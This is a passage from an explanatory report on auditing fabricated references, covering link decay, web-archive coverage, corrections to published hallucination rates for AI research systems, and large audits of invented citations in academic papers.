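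Many of the links in Rao and colleagues' survey may have been between six and eighteen months old when tested, and 8–15% of ordinary pages in the Pew sample went dead over that time. Of the ten systems, only Gemini's deep research agent had a failure rate clearly above that range. Decay alone could explain the overall failure rates of the other nine, although pages that search engines rank highly may last longer than average, in which case decay would explain fewer of the dead links.

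For articles by people, a link's age runs from when the author read the page, which can be months before publication. Klein and colleagues mention a study of biomedical articles in which some links were dead two days after the article came out.

The auditor should record the date of every test, because the expected rate of dead links keeps rising. An auditor checking Howell and Burtis's links would have reported 2,860 failures in 2020 and 3,726 in 2021, from the same reference lists. Comparing two AI systems is only fair if the auditor tests links of the same age at about the same time.

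Dead links also occasionally come back. Of the 2,860 that had failed in 2020, 48 worked a year later. Zittrain and colleagues note that thousands of US government pages went offline during the shutdown of late 2013, so an audit in those weeks would have counted far too many links as dead. Failed links are worth retesting after a week or two.

### What an excess of dead links can show

If an auditor finds 20 dead links among the 100 in the AI system's report, eight of them are no surprise and the rest need another explanation. Let *D* be the share of links that are dead, *r* the share of real links that should be dead by now, and *f* the share that are fabricated. If every fabricated link is dead, then *D* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*r*, which gives:

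*f* = (*D* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With *D* at 20% and *r* at 8%, about 13 of the 100 links would be fabricated. This estimate is very sensitive to *r*. If only 2% of real links should have died, as the 15-year half-life predicts, it rises to 18. If the search index was old and 15% should have died, it falls to six. The method is close to useless for the ten-year-old article. Forty dead links would imply about five fabrications at the Pew rate, but at Hennessey and Ge's rate, 40 is fewer than decay alone would produce.

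The number of dead links also varies by chance, so when eight are expected, anything from three to 13 is fairly ordinary. Even that range assumes that pages die independently, and they often don't. Chapekis and colleagues found that more than a third of the dead pages in their sample were dead because the whole domain had stopped working. If a report takes 15 of its 100 links from one council's website and the council rebuilds it, all 15 may fail on the same day.

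The formula also counts every unexplained failure as a fabrication, so even with the right *r* it gives only an upper limit if some real references have faulty addresses. *A sharing practices review of the visual search and eye movements literature* found 78 publications that said they had shared data or other materials, of which eight had links that didn't give access to them. Two of those links were dead, five led to projects still set to private, and one led to files that wouldn't open. The six that weren't dead could have failed on the day of publication, although none of the eight was fabricated.

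The opposite error is also possible, because some dead links still load a page. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research* describes wikiflic.com, a site for fly-feeding software that nine articles referred to. Its domain had expired and forwarded visitors to a page advertising lewd images. An automated checker that followed the link would probably have recorded a success.

An excess of dead links is much stronger evidence about the whole list than about any one reference. If 13 of the 20 dead links were fabricated, a dead link picked at random would have a 65% chance of being one of them, which is enough reason to investigate it but not to allege fabrication. The chance also varies among the 20, because decay explains a missing page for last summer's council consultation much more easily than a missing journal article.

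A normal failure rate also doesn't show that all of a report's references are real. Eight dead links out of 100 could all be deleted pages, or they could be three deleted pages and five fabricated references in a report that happened to cite unusually stable sites.

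## What an archived copy, or the lack of one, proves

An excess of dead links suggests that a report contains fabricated references, but doesn't show which ones they are. A web archive can sometimes settle an individual case. If an archive saved the council's flood page in 2021, the page existed, and the auditor no longer has to estimate how quickly council websites decay. If no archive has a copy, the auditor needs to know how likely an archive was to save a page like that.

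### What each archive holds

The Wayback Machine has by far the largest public collection. Alam and Graham (2025), in *Lost, But Preserved*, put its growth at over 1.8 billion addresses a day. Its crawlers find many of these by following links. The archive also takes new addresses from news-monitoring projects and Wikipedia edits, and it loads pages that other organisations have crawled. Anyone can add a page through its Save Page Now service.

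Perma.cc saves a page only when a user asks it to, so most web pages have no copy there, and a missing copy is almost no evidence that a page never existed. Zittrain and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for link rot in their study of legal citations, and a law journal that uses it should have a copy of every page it cites.

Common Crawl, the source of the pages in the Pew study, collects pages every month. It says it starts from a list of web domains and explores outwards from there, so it doesn't visit a site that is neither on the list nor linked from other crawled pages. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) notes that the project exists to give researchers web pages in bulk, not to repair dead links. Common Crawl's index can still show that a page once loaded.

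National archives mostly collect websites from their own countries. AlSum, Weigle and colleagues compared 12 archives in *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) and gave the British Library as an example. It collects UK websites, so a search there for *The Japan Times* may find nothing. Archives don't always publish their selection rules or crawl logs, so an outsider often can't tell whether an archive ever tried to save a page.

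The Memento protocol lets a program search many archives at once. The program sends an address to an aggregator, which queries each archive and merges the results into one dated list of copies. Alam and Graham demonstrate MemGator, a free aggregator, using the Smithsonian Institution's home page, si.edu. It found 13,263 captures in the Wayback Machine and 5,813 in ten other archives.

Less famous pages benefit much less from a wider search. In *Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic and English News Stories* (2025), Old Dominion University's web archiving group (WS-DL) searched 18 archives for 2,684 Arabic news stories. The 17 archives other than the Wayback Machine held seven copies in total, covering six stories, all of which the Wayback Machine also had. A Memento search takes little effort and may find a copy in a national archive, but for most obscure pages the Wayback Machine's result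 is effectively the only one.

### How a snapshot can mislead

An archive's crawler saves whatever the server sends, including error pages. WS-DL's *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024) explains that the Internet Archive may keep capturing an address long after the page has disappeared. A long series of captures can therefore be partly or entirely error pages. The archive's full index gives each capture's status code, which identifies ordinary 404s. A soft 404 has code 200 in the archive, as it did on the live site, so the auditor has to open the copy to notice it.

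Redirects cause a similar problem. When a council rebuilds its website and redirects every unknown address to the home page, a crawler that visits an old address records the redirect, as it would for an address that a language model had invented.

The date of a snapshot matters because citing a URL can cause an archive to capture it. Suppose someone adds an AI-written article to Wikipedia that cites an invented URL on a council's website. The archive could find the URL through its feed of Wikipedia edits and save the council's error page that afternoon. An auditor who checked a month later and accepted any snapshot as evidence would wrongly call the reference decayed.

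Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha (2022), in *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia*, studied links that Wikipedia had marked as permanently dead. Most of those that still failed had an archived copy, but many were first archived only after they stopped working. They also found that Wikipedia's screening for faulty copies was too conservative and rejected some usable ones. An archived redirect, for instance, may lead to the page's new address, so an auditor should follow it before dismissing the copy.

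A snapshot proves that a cited page existed if it shows the page itself and dates from before the citation. If a report came out in June 2026 and the archive has a readable copy of the flood page from March, the reference isn't fabricated, although the auditor still has to read the copy to see whether it gives the cost of the barrier. A copy from July is weaker evidence, because the council could have created or rewritten the page after the report came out. It may still be convincing if the page has a publication date earlier than the report's and matches the title in the reference.

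All of this relies on the archive having kept the copy unaltered. An operator or an intruder could change a stored page, and an ordinary visitor would have no way to notice. Where an accusation depends on a single copy, it is worth looking for a matching one in an archive that a different organisation runs. (Archive-It, a subscription service, belongs to the Internet Archive and doesn't count as independent.)

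### How a search can miss a snapshot

An archive files each copy under an address, and a search for a slightly different address may find nothing. AlSum and colleagues found a copy of icsc.org.uk/index.html in the British Library's archive, which had no copies under icsc.org.uk alone. When they shortened addresses from the archive's own search results to the site name, the archive had copies for only 77% of the shortened addresses. Tracking tags can cause the same problem, and may have done so for the four OpenAI models whose dead links had no snapshots.

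The type of lookup also matters. The Internet Archive offers a quick lookup, which returns the snapshot closest to a requested date, and a full index called CDX, which lists every capture with its date and status code. Rao and colleagues cite the quick lookup as their method. *Wayback machine*, a page of software documentation, notes that an empty answer from the quick lookup can mean either that the archive has no copy or that the copy is "currently not accessible". Browserless' *Wayback Machine Snapshot Search* reports that the quick lookup can return nothing even for popular home pages if the request omits the date. Browserless sells browser automation and isn't a strong source for this, but anyone can check it by repeating the empty lookups in the full index. Rao and colleagues don't mention doing this.

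Large audits also run into the archive's own limits. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, says in the Internet Archive's guide to the publisher dispute that the service uses "rate limiting, filtering, and monitoring" to prevent abuse. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of tracking software on health websites, shows how much these controls can restrict research. It retrieved only two snapshots a year for each site and tried each one up to ten times. It also covered only home pages, partly because of "inconsistent archiving of internal pages".

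An archive lookup can fail because the service is down. In October 2024, an attack flooded the Internet Archive with traffic, and a data breach around the same time led it to take services offline to secure its data. Any lookup that fails because of an outage or a rate limit belongs under "not checked".

A page can be real even if the Wayback Machine has no copy of it. *Who and What Links to the Internet Archive* (2013) examined addresses that visitors had requested from the Wayback Machine without success. Of the 2,441 requested by people, 620 (25%) were live on the web, as were 33% of the much larger number requested by automated programs. The researchers later searched again for all 211,825 missing addresses, and by then the Wayback Machine had copies of 56,503.

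Part of the reason was that the archive could then take between six months and two years to publish what it had crawled. A page that someone saves on request now normally appears straight away, but it still makes sense to repeat a lookup that finds nothing before accusing anybody.

### How much of the web the archives cover

Estimates of archive coverage vary even more than estimates of link rot, mainly because crawlers are far more likely to visit some kinds of page than others.

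| Study | Pages sampled | Share with an archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ainsworth and colleagues, 2012 | Sites listed in a web directory | 78% |
| Ainsworth and colleagues, 2012 | Pages that people had bookmarked | 41% |
| Ainsworth and colleagues, 2012 | Random pages from search engines | 17% |
| Ainsworth and colleagues, 2012 | Targets of shortened links | 7% |
| AlSum and colleagues, 2013 | Home pages | 79–98% |
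| Alkwai and colleagues, 2015 | Arabic pages | 54% |
| WS-DL, 2025 | Arabic news stories, 1999–2022 | 53% |
| WS-DL, 2025 | English news stories, 1999–2022 | 58% |
| Internet Archive, 2026 | Dead pages, all kinds in the Pew data | 62% |
| Internet Archive, 2026 | Dead pages, general web sample | 48% |

The first four rows come from *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012), which sampled 1,000 addresses of each kind. The table gives only the Internet Archive's holdings. The paper's headline range is higher, 35–90%, because it also includes temporary copies kept by search engines. Google and Bing dropped those copies within about a month, so they would be of little use for a page that disappeared last year.

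So many of the web directory's pages were archived because the archive used the directory as a starting point for its crawls. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that public interest in a page largely determines whether an archive saves it. AlSum and colleagues' figures of 79–98% cover only home pages, which are the easiest pages for a crawler to find and which reports rarely cite.

Pages deeper within a site are archived less often. In *How Well Are Arabic Websites Archived?*, Alkwai, Nelson and Weigle (2015) looked for 300,646 Arabic pages in several archives. They found no copy for 46% of the pages, and most of the copies they did find were of pages near the top level of a site. Archives therefore tend to miss pages like the council's flood page, which is several folders down on a local government site.

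WS-DL's newer figures for news stories are hardly better, though they cover only four news sites owned by Arabic media companies, with one typical day of stories for each year.

The last two rows are the most relevant to dead links, because they leave out pages that still work. The Internet Archive obtained the Pew researchers' list of URLs and looked them up in the Wayback Machine. In the full set of 5.4 million, which includes news, government and Wikipedia links, 26% of all pages were dead and 16% were dead but archived, so 62% of the dead pages had an archived copy. The figure for live pages was 76%, so a study that samples only working pages will probably overstate the chance of finding a copy of a dead one.

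Two details make the 62% and 48% hard to apply. First, the Pew sample came from Common Crawl, whose recent data the Wayback Machine has loaded. Almost all the dead pages from the last three years of the general sample therefore had copies, which would not be true of recent pages from elsewhere. Only 38% of the dead pages from 2013 had copies. Second, there is an error in the article's opening summary, which credits the Wayback Machine with rescuing "roughly 15% of those otherwise dead pages". According to the text below it, 15% is the share of all the 2013 pages that were dead and had copies. The same error appears in the archive's guide to the publisher dispute. Anyone who took 15% as the share of dead pages with copies would wrongly conclude that a missing snapshot is worthless as evidence.

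None of these samples consists of pages that an AI system cited. The Internet Archive also checked about 88,000 outside links from 2013 *New York Times* articles, which at least lead to pages that a writer chose. It found that 40% of the links were dead and that it had copies of about 95% of those, or 38% of all the links. The 95% figure is probably too high for links in general, because the archive took the articles from its own collection and is more likely to hold a page if it also holds an article that links to it.

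The search logs of Amani and colleagues allow a more direct estimate of the archive's coverage. Among dead links that a search tool had returned, 45% of ChatGPT's and 56% of Claude's had archived snapshots. If all those addresses once led to real pages, these shares are the archive's coverage of dead pages that AI systems cited. If some addresses in the search index were faulty, the true coverage is somewhat higher. Coverage could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about half to about nine-tenths, but the lower half of that range has better support for pages that are already dead.

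### Publishers that block archives

The Internet Archive's coverage of recent news is probably getting worse. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that 241 news sites in nine countries disallow at least one of the archive's four crawlers. Many belong to USA Today Co., the largest US newspaper publisher. The *New York Times* went further in late 2025 with what Graham calls a "hard block". By June 2026, more than 340 local news outlets alone were blocking the archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

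The publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive instead of paying for them. Lozo (2026) notes that some of the same outlets still use the Wayback Machine in their own reporting. Andrew Deck, one of the journalists who first reported the blocking, said none of the publishers he had spoken to could point to direct evidence of an AI company taking their articles this way.

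Blocking can also hide copies that already exist. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes how *The Guardian* withdrew from the Internet Archive's APIs and had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine. A program that looks up a deleted *Guardian* article could then get the same empty result as it would for an article that never existed.

Reddit announced in 2025 that it would block the archive too. This matters for AI citations because GPT-5.1 took so many of its links from Reddit. A 2026 thread that a user later deleted may never have been archived, and the archive test would then label the link as probably fabricated. A missing snapshot is no evidence about pages published after a site began blocking the archive.

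### What a missing snapshot adds for one link

The coverage, *c*, is the fraction of decayed addresses that have an archived snapshot, so a decayed address will lack one with probability 1 − *c*. If archives almost never hold copies of invented addresses, finding no snapshot multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 1/(1 − *c*). This factor is ten at 90% coverage, five at 80% and two at 50%.

In the AI-written report with 20 dead links, 13 were probably fabricated and seven decayed, so a dead link picked at random has a 65% chance of being fabricated. If archives cover 80% of real pages, only one or two of the seven decayed links would lack a snapshot, and a dead link without a snapshot would have a 90% chance of being fabricated. With 50% coverage, that chance would be 79%.

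Suppose a second report has eight dead links, one fabricated and seven decayed. The chance that any one of them is fabricated starts at about 13%. A missing snapshot raises it to 42% if archive coverage is 80%, and to 22% if coverage is 50%, so the reference is still more likely to be real than invented. If the link is to a newspaper that blocks the archive, a missing snapshot leaves the chance at 13%. The newer systems in the study by Onweller and colleagues have few dead links, so their reports are probably closer to this second report than to the first.

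### Correcting the published rates

The same reasoning gives a correction for a whole set of links. Let *H* be the share of all links that are dead and have no snapshot, and *S* the share that are dead but have one. Rao and colleagues call these links "hallucinated" and "stale". Let *f* be the share of all links that are really invented.

Suppose first that no invented address has a snapshot. All the links in *S* are then decayed, and they make up a fraction *c* of all the decayed links. The total share of decayed links must be *S*/*c*. Subtracting those with snapshots leaves the decayed links that the archive missed:

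*S*/*c* − *S* = *S*(1 − *c*)/*c*

These missed links are part of *H*, and the rest of *H* is invented:

*f* = *H* − *S*(1 − *c*)/*c*

For OpenAI's Deep Research, 3.5% of links are dead with no snapshot (*H*) and 6.6% are dead with one (*S*). If the archive covers 80% of real dead pages, decayed links make up 8.25% of the total, and 1.65% are decayed links with no snapshot. Subtracting that 1.65% from *H* leaves about 1.9% of links as invented, a little over half the published rate.

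The result falls to zero when *c* equals *S*/(*H* + *S*), the share of dead links that have snapshots. At that coverage, decay and gaps in the archive would explain every dead link. The table applies the formula to the published percentages for six of the ten systems. Rao and colleagues did not make this correction.

| System | Published rate | At 90% coverage | At 80% | At 65% | At 50% | Coverage at which the rate is zero |
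|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0 | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0 | 62% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 28% |

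The correction for incomplete archive coverage barely changes the estimated fabrication rates for the Gemini models, but it could reduce those for the two Claude models and OpenAI's agent to zero. The Internet Archive found archived copies of 62% of the dead pages in the Pew data, and the three rates reach zero at almost exactly that level of coverage. These three systems quite possibly invented no addresses, but if coverage was 90%, they may have invented between two and three in every hundred.

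A zero in the table at 50% coverage means the formula gave a negative number, which is impossible. Coverage for those systems' dead links must have been higher than 50%, unless some of their snapshots are misleading. For OpenAI, it must have been at least about 65%, give or take sampling error, because that share of all its dead links had snapshots.

This minimum is also useful for judging Gemini's agent, which answered the same 100 questions. If the archive covered its sources as well as it covered OpenAI's, at least 10.5% of its links remain unexplained. The two agents may well have cited different kinds of site, since Gemini's gave 113 links per question and OpenAI's gave 41, and citing more pages probably means citing more obscure ones. But coverage would have to drop to 28% before decay could explain all of those links. The high rate of unexplained links for Gemini's agent is the survey's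 most secure finding, though "unexplained" still includes timeouts, rate-limited pages and snapshots that the quick lookup missed.

The other four systems are the OpenAI models with no archived dead links. With *S* at zero, the formula returns the published rate for any coverage above zero. This isn't strong evidence that the models invented every dead link, because *c* has to be the chance that the lookup finds a copy, which can be lower than the chance that one exists. If tracking tags made every lookup fail, *c* was zero and the formula is undefined.

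### Whether the published rates are lower bounds

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as "conservative lower bounds", meaning that the true rates of invention are at least as high. But the correction lowers the rate for every system that had any snapshots. They partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that real pages missing from the archive "over-count hallucinated ones". In the methods section, however, they write that incomplete coverage can cause some hallucinated addresses to pass as stale. That can't be right, because an address only counts as stale if the archive has a snapshot of it.

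A misleading snapshot could make an invented address pass as stale. If the archive saved a soft 404 or a redirect at that address, the lookup finds a copy and classifies the link as stale instead of hallucinated. Rao and colleagues list such copies as the only plausible cause of over-counting hallucinated links, but these copies would cause under-counting. This is the best argument for treating the count as a lower bound, and we can calculate how common misleading copies would have to be for it to hold.

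Let *a* be the share of invented addresses that have a snapshot. The general form of the correction, with *D* for all dead links (*H* + *S*), is:

*f* = (*cD* − *S*)/(*c* − *a*)

When *a* is zero, this is the same as the earlier formula. The published rate is a lower bound only if misleading snapshots cause at least as many invented links to be missed as gaps in the archive cause decayed links to be counted as invented. At 80% coverage, this requires misleading snapshots for about 8% of the invented addresses from Gemini's agent, which is believable. For OpenAI's agent it requires about 38%, which is hard to believe unless most of its invented addresses were on sites that forward every unknown address.

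If *a* and *c* are equal, the formula's denominator is zero and the archive test fails completely, because snapshots carry no information about which links are invented. The ChatGPT data from Amani and colleagues look close to this case, since dead links from searches and from memory had snapshots about equally often. But their memory group probably included many real addresses that the model recalled, so the data don't show that invented addresses have snapshots as often as real ones.

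Rao and colleagues defend the lower bound mainly on the grounds that they excluded ambiguous addresses. Their program didn't count a 403 as a dead link, although some of those addresses may have been dead or invented. They also point out that most of the "unknown" addresses turned out to be live or blocked when re-tested in a browser. From this they argue that excluding ambiguous addresses removes far more live links than dead ones, so the net error is towards under-counting.

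The first part of this reply is reasonable, but the second doesn't support it. Leaving live pages out of a count of dead links is correct and doesn't lower the count. Only the 11% that were dead could have been wrongly left out. Scaled up, they come to about 649 of 29,384 links, or 2.2%, and some of those would be decayed. This figure also comes from urlhealth, which sets aside many codes that the survey's program counted as dead, so the survey could have missed far fewer dead links.

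The exclusion most relevant to the survey is links that returned 403 errors. Depending on the model, these made up 6.6% to 17.0% of links on ExpertQA, mostly to academic publishers. The re-test found only 0.3% of them dead, so counting those would add at most about 0.05 percentage points to the rate of dead links.

The 84% of 403s that were still blocked in the re-test remain uncertain, since a blocked address may be real or invented. If one in twenty of these links were invented, the published rate for a model with 17.0% of its links returning 403s would understate invention by about 0.7 points. For OpenAI's agent, the archive's gaps at 80% coverage would overstate it by about 1.65 points.

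In their discussion of limitations, Rao and colleagues call the estimates "approximate", which is closer to what the evidence supports. Someone could improve the estimates with little work by removing tracking tags from the dead links, looking them up again in the full index, and keeping only successful copies from before each report's date. The coverage figure in the formula could then come from a sample of dead pages from the same sites that are known to have been real.

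## Machine inventions, human slips and false entries in databases

An archive or an index can sometimes show that a source never existed, but not who made it up. Suppose the council confirms that it never published the flood page. A language model or a person may have invented the page, or the writer may have copied the reference from a database that already listed it. The judges in *Whiting* could ignore these differences because they held the lawyers responsible whatever the cause. But the cause matters to a developer who wants to fix a model, and to anyone about to write that a named person used AI.

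### Phantom references before chatbots

People cited nonexistent works long before they could ask a chatbot for references. One example is "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* (2000). Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found nearly 400 articles citing it in Web of Science, a commercial citation index. The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one. About 90% of the citations came from one series of conference proceedings, Procedia, so many authors probably left the sample in their reference lists.

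An auditor who found this reference today might well blame a language model. The first author's surname is one letter different from that of a real psychologist, John van de Geer, and the journal's name is one letter different from that of a real journal, which published nothing before 2002.

The missing "Heimdallr" paper is another early case. According to *GhostCite*, the reference appeared in a paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so a chatbot is an unlikely source.

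### How audits estimate the machine's share

Large audits measure how many references matched no known work before language models came into wide use, and treat that as the background rate of human mistakes and checking errors. They attribute any later rise to models, without establishing who invented each reference.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. A program looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles the program had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched, and the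 researchers looked these up in Google Scholar.

For each month, they estimated how much more likely a reference was to be unmatched than in November 2022, holding the mix of cited journals and conferences constant. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central and 1.91 on SSRN. Multiplying these increases by the number of references gives about 12,700 invented references for that month. They extended the trend to December to get their headline figure of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

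The method also gives the probability *p* that a model invented any one unmatched reference. If *u* is the background rate and *ε* is the increase since then:

*p* = *ε* / (*ε* + *u*)

If 0.4% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.8% are now, *p* is 50%, and an accusation against any one author would be as likely to be wrong as right. Zhao and colleagues use *p* to compare groups of references, not to judge single ones.

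Four smaller or narrower audits allow a similar comparison. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*; beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of the letter. *GhostCite* covers 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and *HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 from three conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). The last column, calculated from the two rates, shows how much of the later total exceeds the earlier rate, which is the most this method could attribute to models.

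| Audit | Earlier rate | Later rate | Excess as a share of the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | 0.89% of papers (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) | 45% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | 0.28% of papers (2024) | 2.59% (2025) | 89% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers (2023) | 51.3 (late 2025) | 92% |
| Bienz and colleagues | No papers (2021) | 3.7% of papers (2025) | 100% |

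All four rates rose, but the share of later cases beyond what the earlier rate would predict ranges from under half to all of them. *GhostCite* has the lowest share partly because it also counts real works with badly wrong titles, an error people were already copying from one another before chatbots. At those eight conferences, the earlier rate would account for more than half of the papers affected in 2025.

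Bienz and colleagues found no invented references for 2021, but this doesn't show that people never invent them. At *GhostCite*'s earlier rate, a set of 353 papers, the size of the 2025 proceedings, would include about three with an invalid reference, and about one such set in 20 would include none.

Two of the audits also lack a baseline from before ChatGPT. *HalluCitation Matters* starts in 2024, so its earlier rate may already include some machine inventions, and subtracting it would then underestimate the excess. Topaz and colleagues start in 2023, but they estimate that papers written with AI help would have reached PubMed Central only from mid-2024, because journals take months to publish.

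### What the audits did with works missing from the indexes

A program can't distinguish a real but unindexed work from an invented one. If unindexed works are equally common every year, they raise the background rate but don't change the increase. They do matter when an audit counts individual references as fabricated, so each team had to deal with them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* counts a work as real if Google Scholar lists the document itself, or if it appears there only as a citation in at least three other papers. This rule protects obscure real works, but it would also count the Van der Geer article as real. For PubMed Central, the team dropped references to any journal or conference that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many were real publications in other languages, but this would also remove most invented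 journals. Both choices make the estimate more cautious.

Topaz and colleagues avoided most unindexed works by checking only the 77% of references that carried a PubMed number. They compared each reference with the record under its number, then searched for mismatched works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a mismatch as a reference error if they found the work under a different number, and as fabricated if they found it nowhere. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives 2,564 affected papers, which appears to be the number with one or two fabricated references, since another 246 had three or more.) Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabricated.

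That total, for just over three years, is about half of the 8,140 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap probably comes from the PubMed filter. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch it only if a person or program had attached another article's number to it. But Zhao and colleagues' estimate also includes anything else that made real references harder to match, and they presumably scaled it up from a one-in-ten sample. The true number could lie well between the two.

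The conference audits relied on people. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that *GhostCite*'s program had flagged. They found that 1,301 were real works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, which left 739 invalid. *HalluCitation Matters* considered only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, both of which have nearly complete public lists of their papers. People then checked the candidates. Bienz and colleagues looked up the cited pages in the cited volume.

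The Dutch group Data School used a language model with web search to look for references that the databases lacked (*How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*, 2026). The group deliberately let the model clear a reference but never mark one as fabricated, and people checked the rest.

The largest audits exclude most web pages, so an auditor can learn very little from their rates about how often models invent pages like the council's.

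### Other explanations for the rise

Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the increase, as Practical Neurology notes. They mention several possible causes, including careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes, and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. They found that one pair of authors wrote 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on unrelated fashionable subjects such as gene editing and gut bacteria.

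Paper mills can use language models too, so the two explanations often overlap. But mills probably can't account for most of the increase on arXiv. If a few bad manuscripts were responsible, the share of papers with mostly unmatched references should have risen sharply. Zhao and colleagues found that it rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 points. It seems more likely that many authors each accepted a few bad suggestions from language models.

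Changes in indexing are harder to rule out. PubMed Central recently began adding preprints, and Zhao and colleagues removed these to keep the change from affecting the trend. A delay in indexing could still produce a false increase. An audit in late 2025 would find nearly all the real papers from 2021 in the indexes but might miss some from the month before, so recent reference lists would look worse. The Google Scholar search should find many of the missed papers, but not all.

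The best evidence that models are a major cause is that unmatched references became more common where AI writing did. Across arXiv's subfields, estimated AI use in abstracts had a correlation of 0.44 with the rate of invented references, and individual papers showed the same pattern. The correlation is moderate support, since detectors of AI writing make mistakes and a hurried author may both use a chatbot and copy references carelessly. Together with the timing, it is a strong case that models caused much of the increase, but it can't be used to determine who invented any particular reference.

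### Signs that a model wrote a reference

For a single reference, an auditor has to rely on how it looks. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 references that GPTZero had identified as hallucinated in 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers:

| Main problem | References |
|---|---|
| Invented authors, title and publication details | 66 |
| Real and false details mixed together | 27 |
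| A valid identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| A plausible title for which no work exists | 1 |

One person coded all 100 references, relying on GPTZero's list. The coding procedure gave every reference both a main and a secondary category, so it was almost bound to produce the result Ansari stresses, that all 100 combined several kinds of failure.

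Including secondary categories, 33 of the 100 had a valid identifier that belonged to another paper. Such a mismatch is suspicious, but a person can also paste the wrong identifier, and İlter's audit found that error in references to real works. A mismatch is stronger evidence of invention when nobody can find the title either, though a person rather than an AI could still have invented the reference.

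Placeholders seem like an obvious sign of a machine, but the authors who cited Van der Geer also left sample text in their papers.

Several bad references in one paper make fabrication more likely. In *HalluCitation Matters*, human checkers confirmed a fabrication in 5% of the papers with one flagged reference, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more. A model can easily produce a batch of false references, but so can a paper mill. A single false reference doesn't rule out a model, since about 89% of the affected papers in *GhostCite* had only one invalid reference, and 92% of those in Ansari's sample had one or two.

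Invented names that recur, like the pair of co-authors in İlter's audit, can also point to a model. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes research from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on names that models repeatedly give to made-up experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. "Elena Vasquez" was especially common in text from Claude Sonnet 4. But the study concerns bylines on whole AI-written documents, not names in reference lists. Its lead author also expects the names to become less reliable clues, because other models now train on text that contains them.

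A ChatGPT tracking tag in a link is good evidence that ChatGPT supplied the link, but not that it invented the source. Bienz and colleagues found such a tag on a reference to a real work, in a paper whose authors acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

Asking a model to produce the reference again doesn't show conclusively whether a model invented it. *GhostCite* tested 13 models and found that invented references were less likely than real ones to recur when a model answered the same request again. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely invented reference, though an earlier version may well have produced such references.

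An admission is better evidence than any of these signs. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a dental journal article that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. One co-author said a language model had suggested the citation. Without an admission, a chat log or an earlier draft, the date is often the most useful fact, as with the Heimdallr paper.

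### How an invented work gets into a database

Even when a model did write a false reference, it may not have invented it. Ansari traced one of the 66 complete inventions, a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, to the first version of another team's preprint, and suggests that a model learned the reference in training. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, doubts that this happens much, because such errors make up a tiny share of the training data. A person or a chatbot with web search could also have copied the reference from the preprint.

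Google Scholar makes this kind of copying easier. When it finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". Many such entries describe real works that are not online. But an entry for an invented work looks the same, and its citation count rises as more papers repeat the reference.

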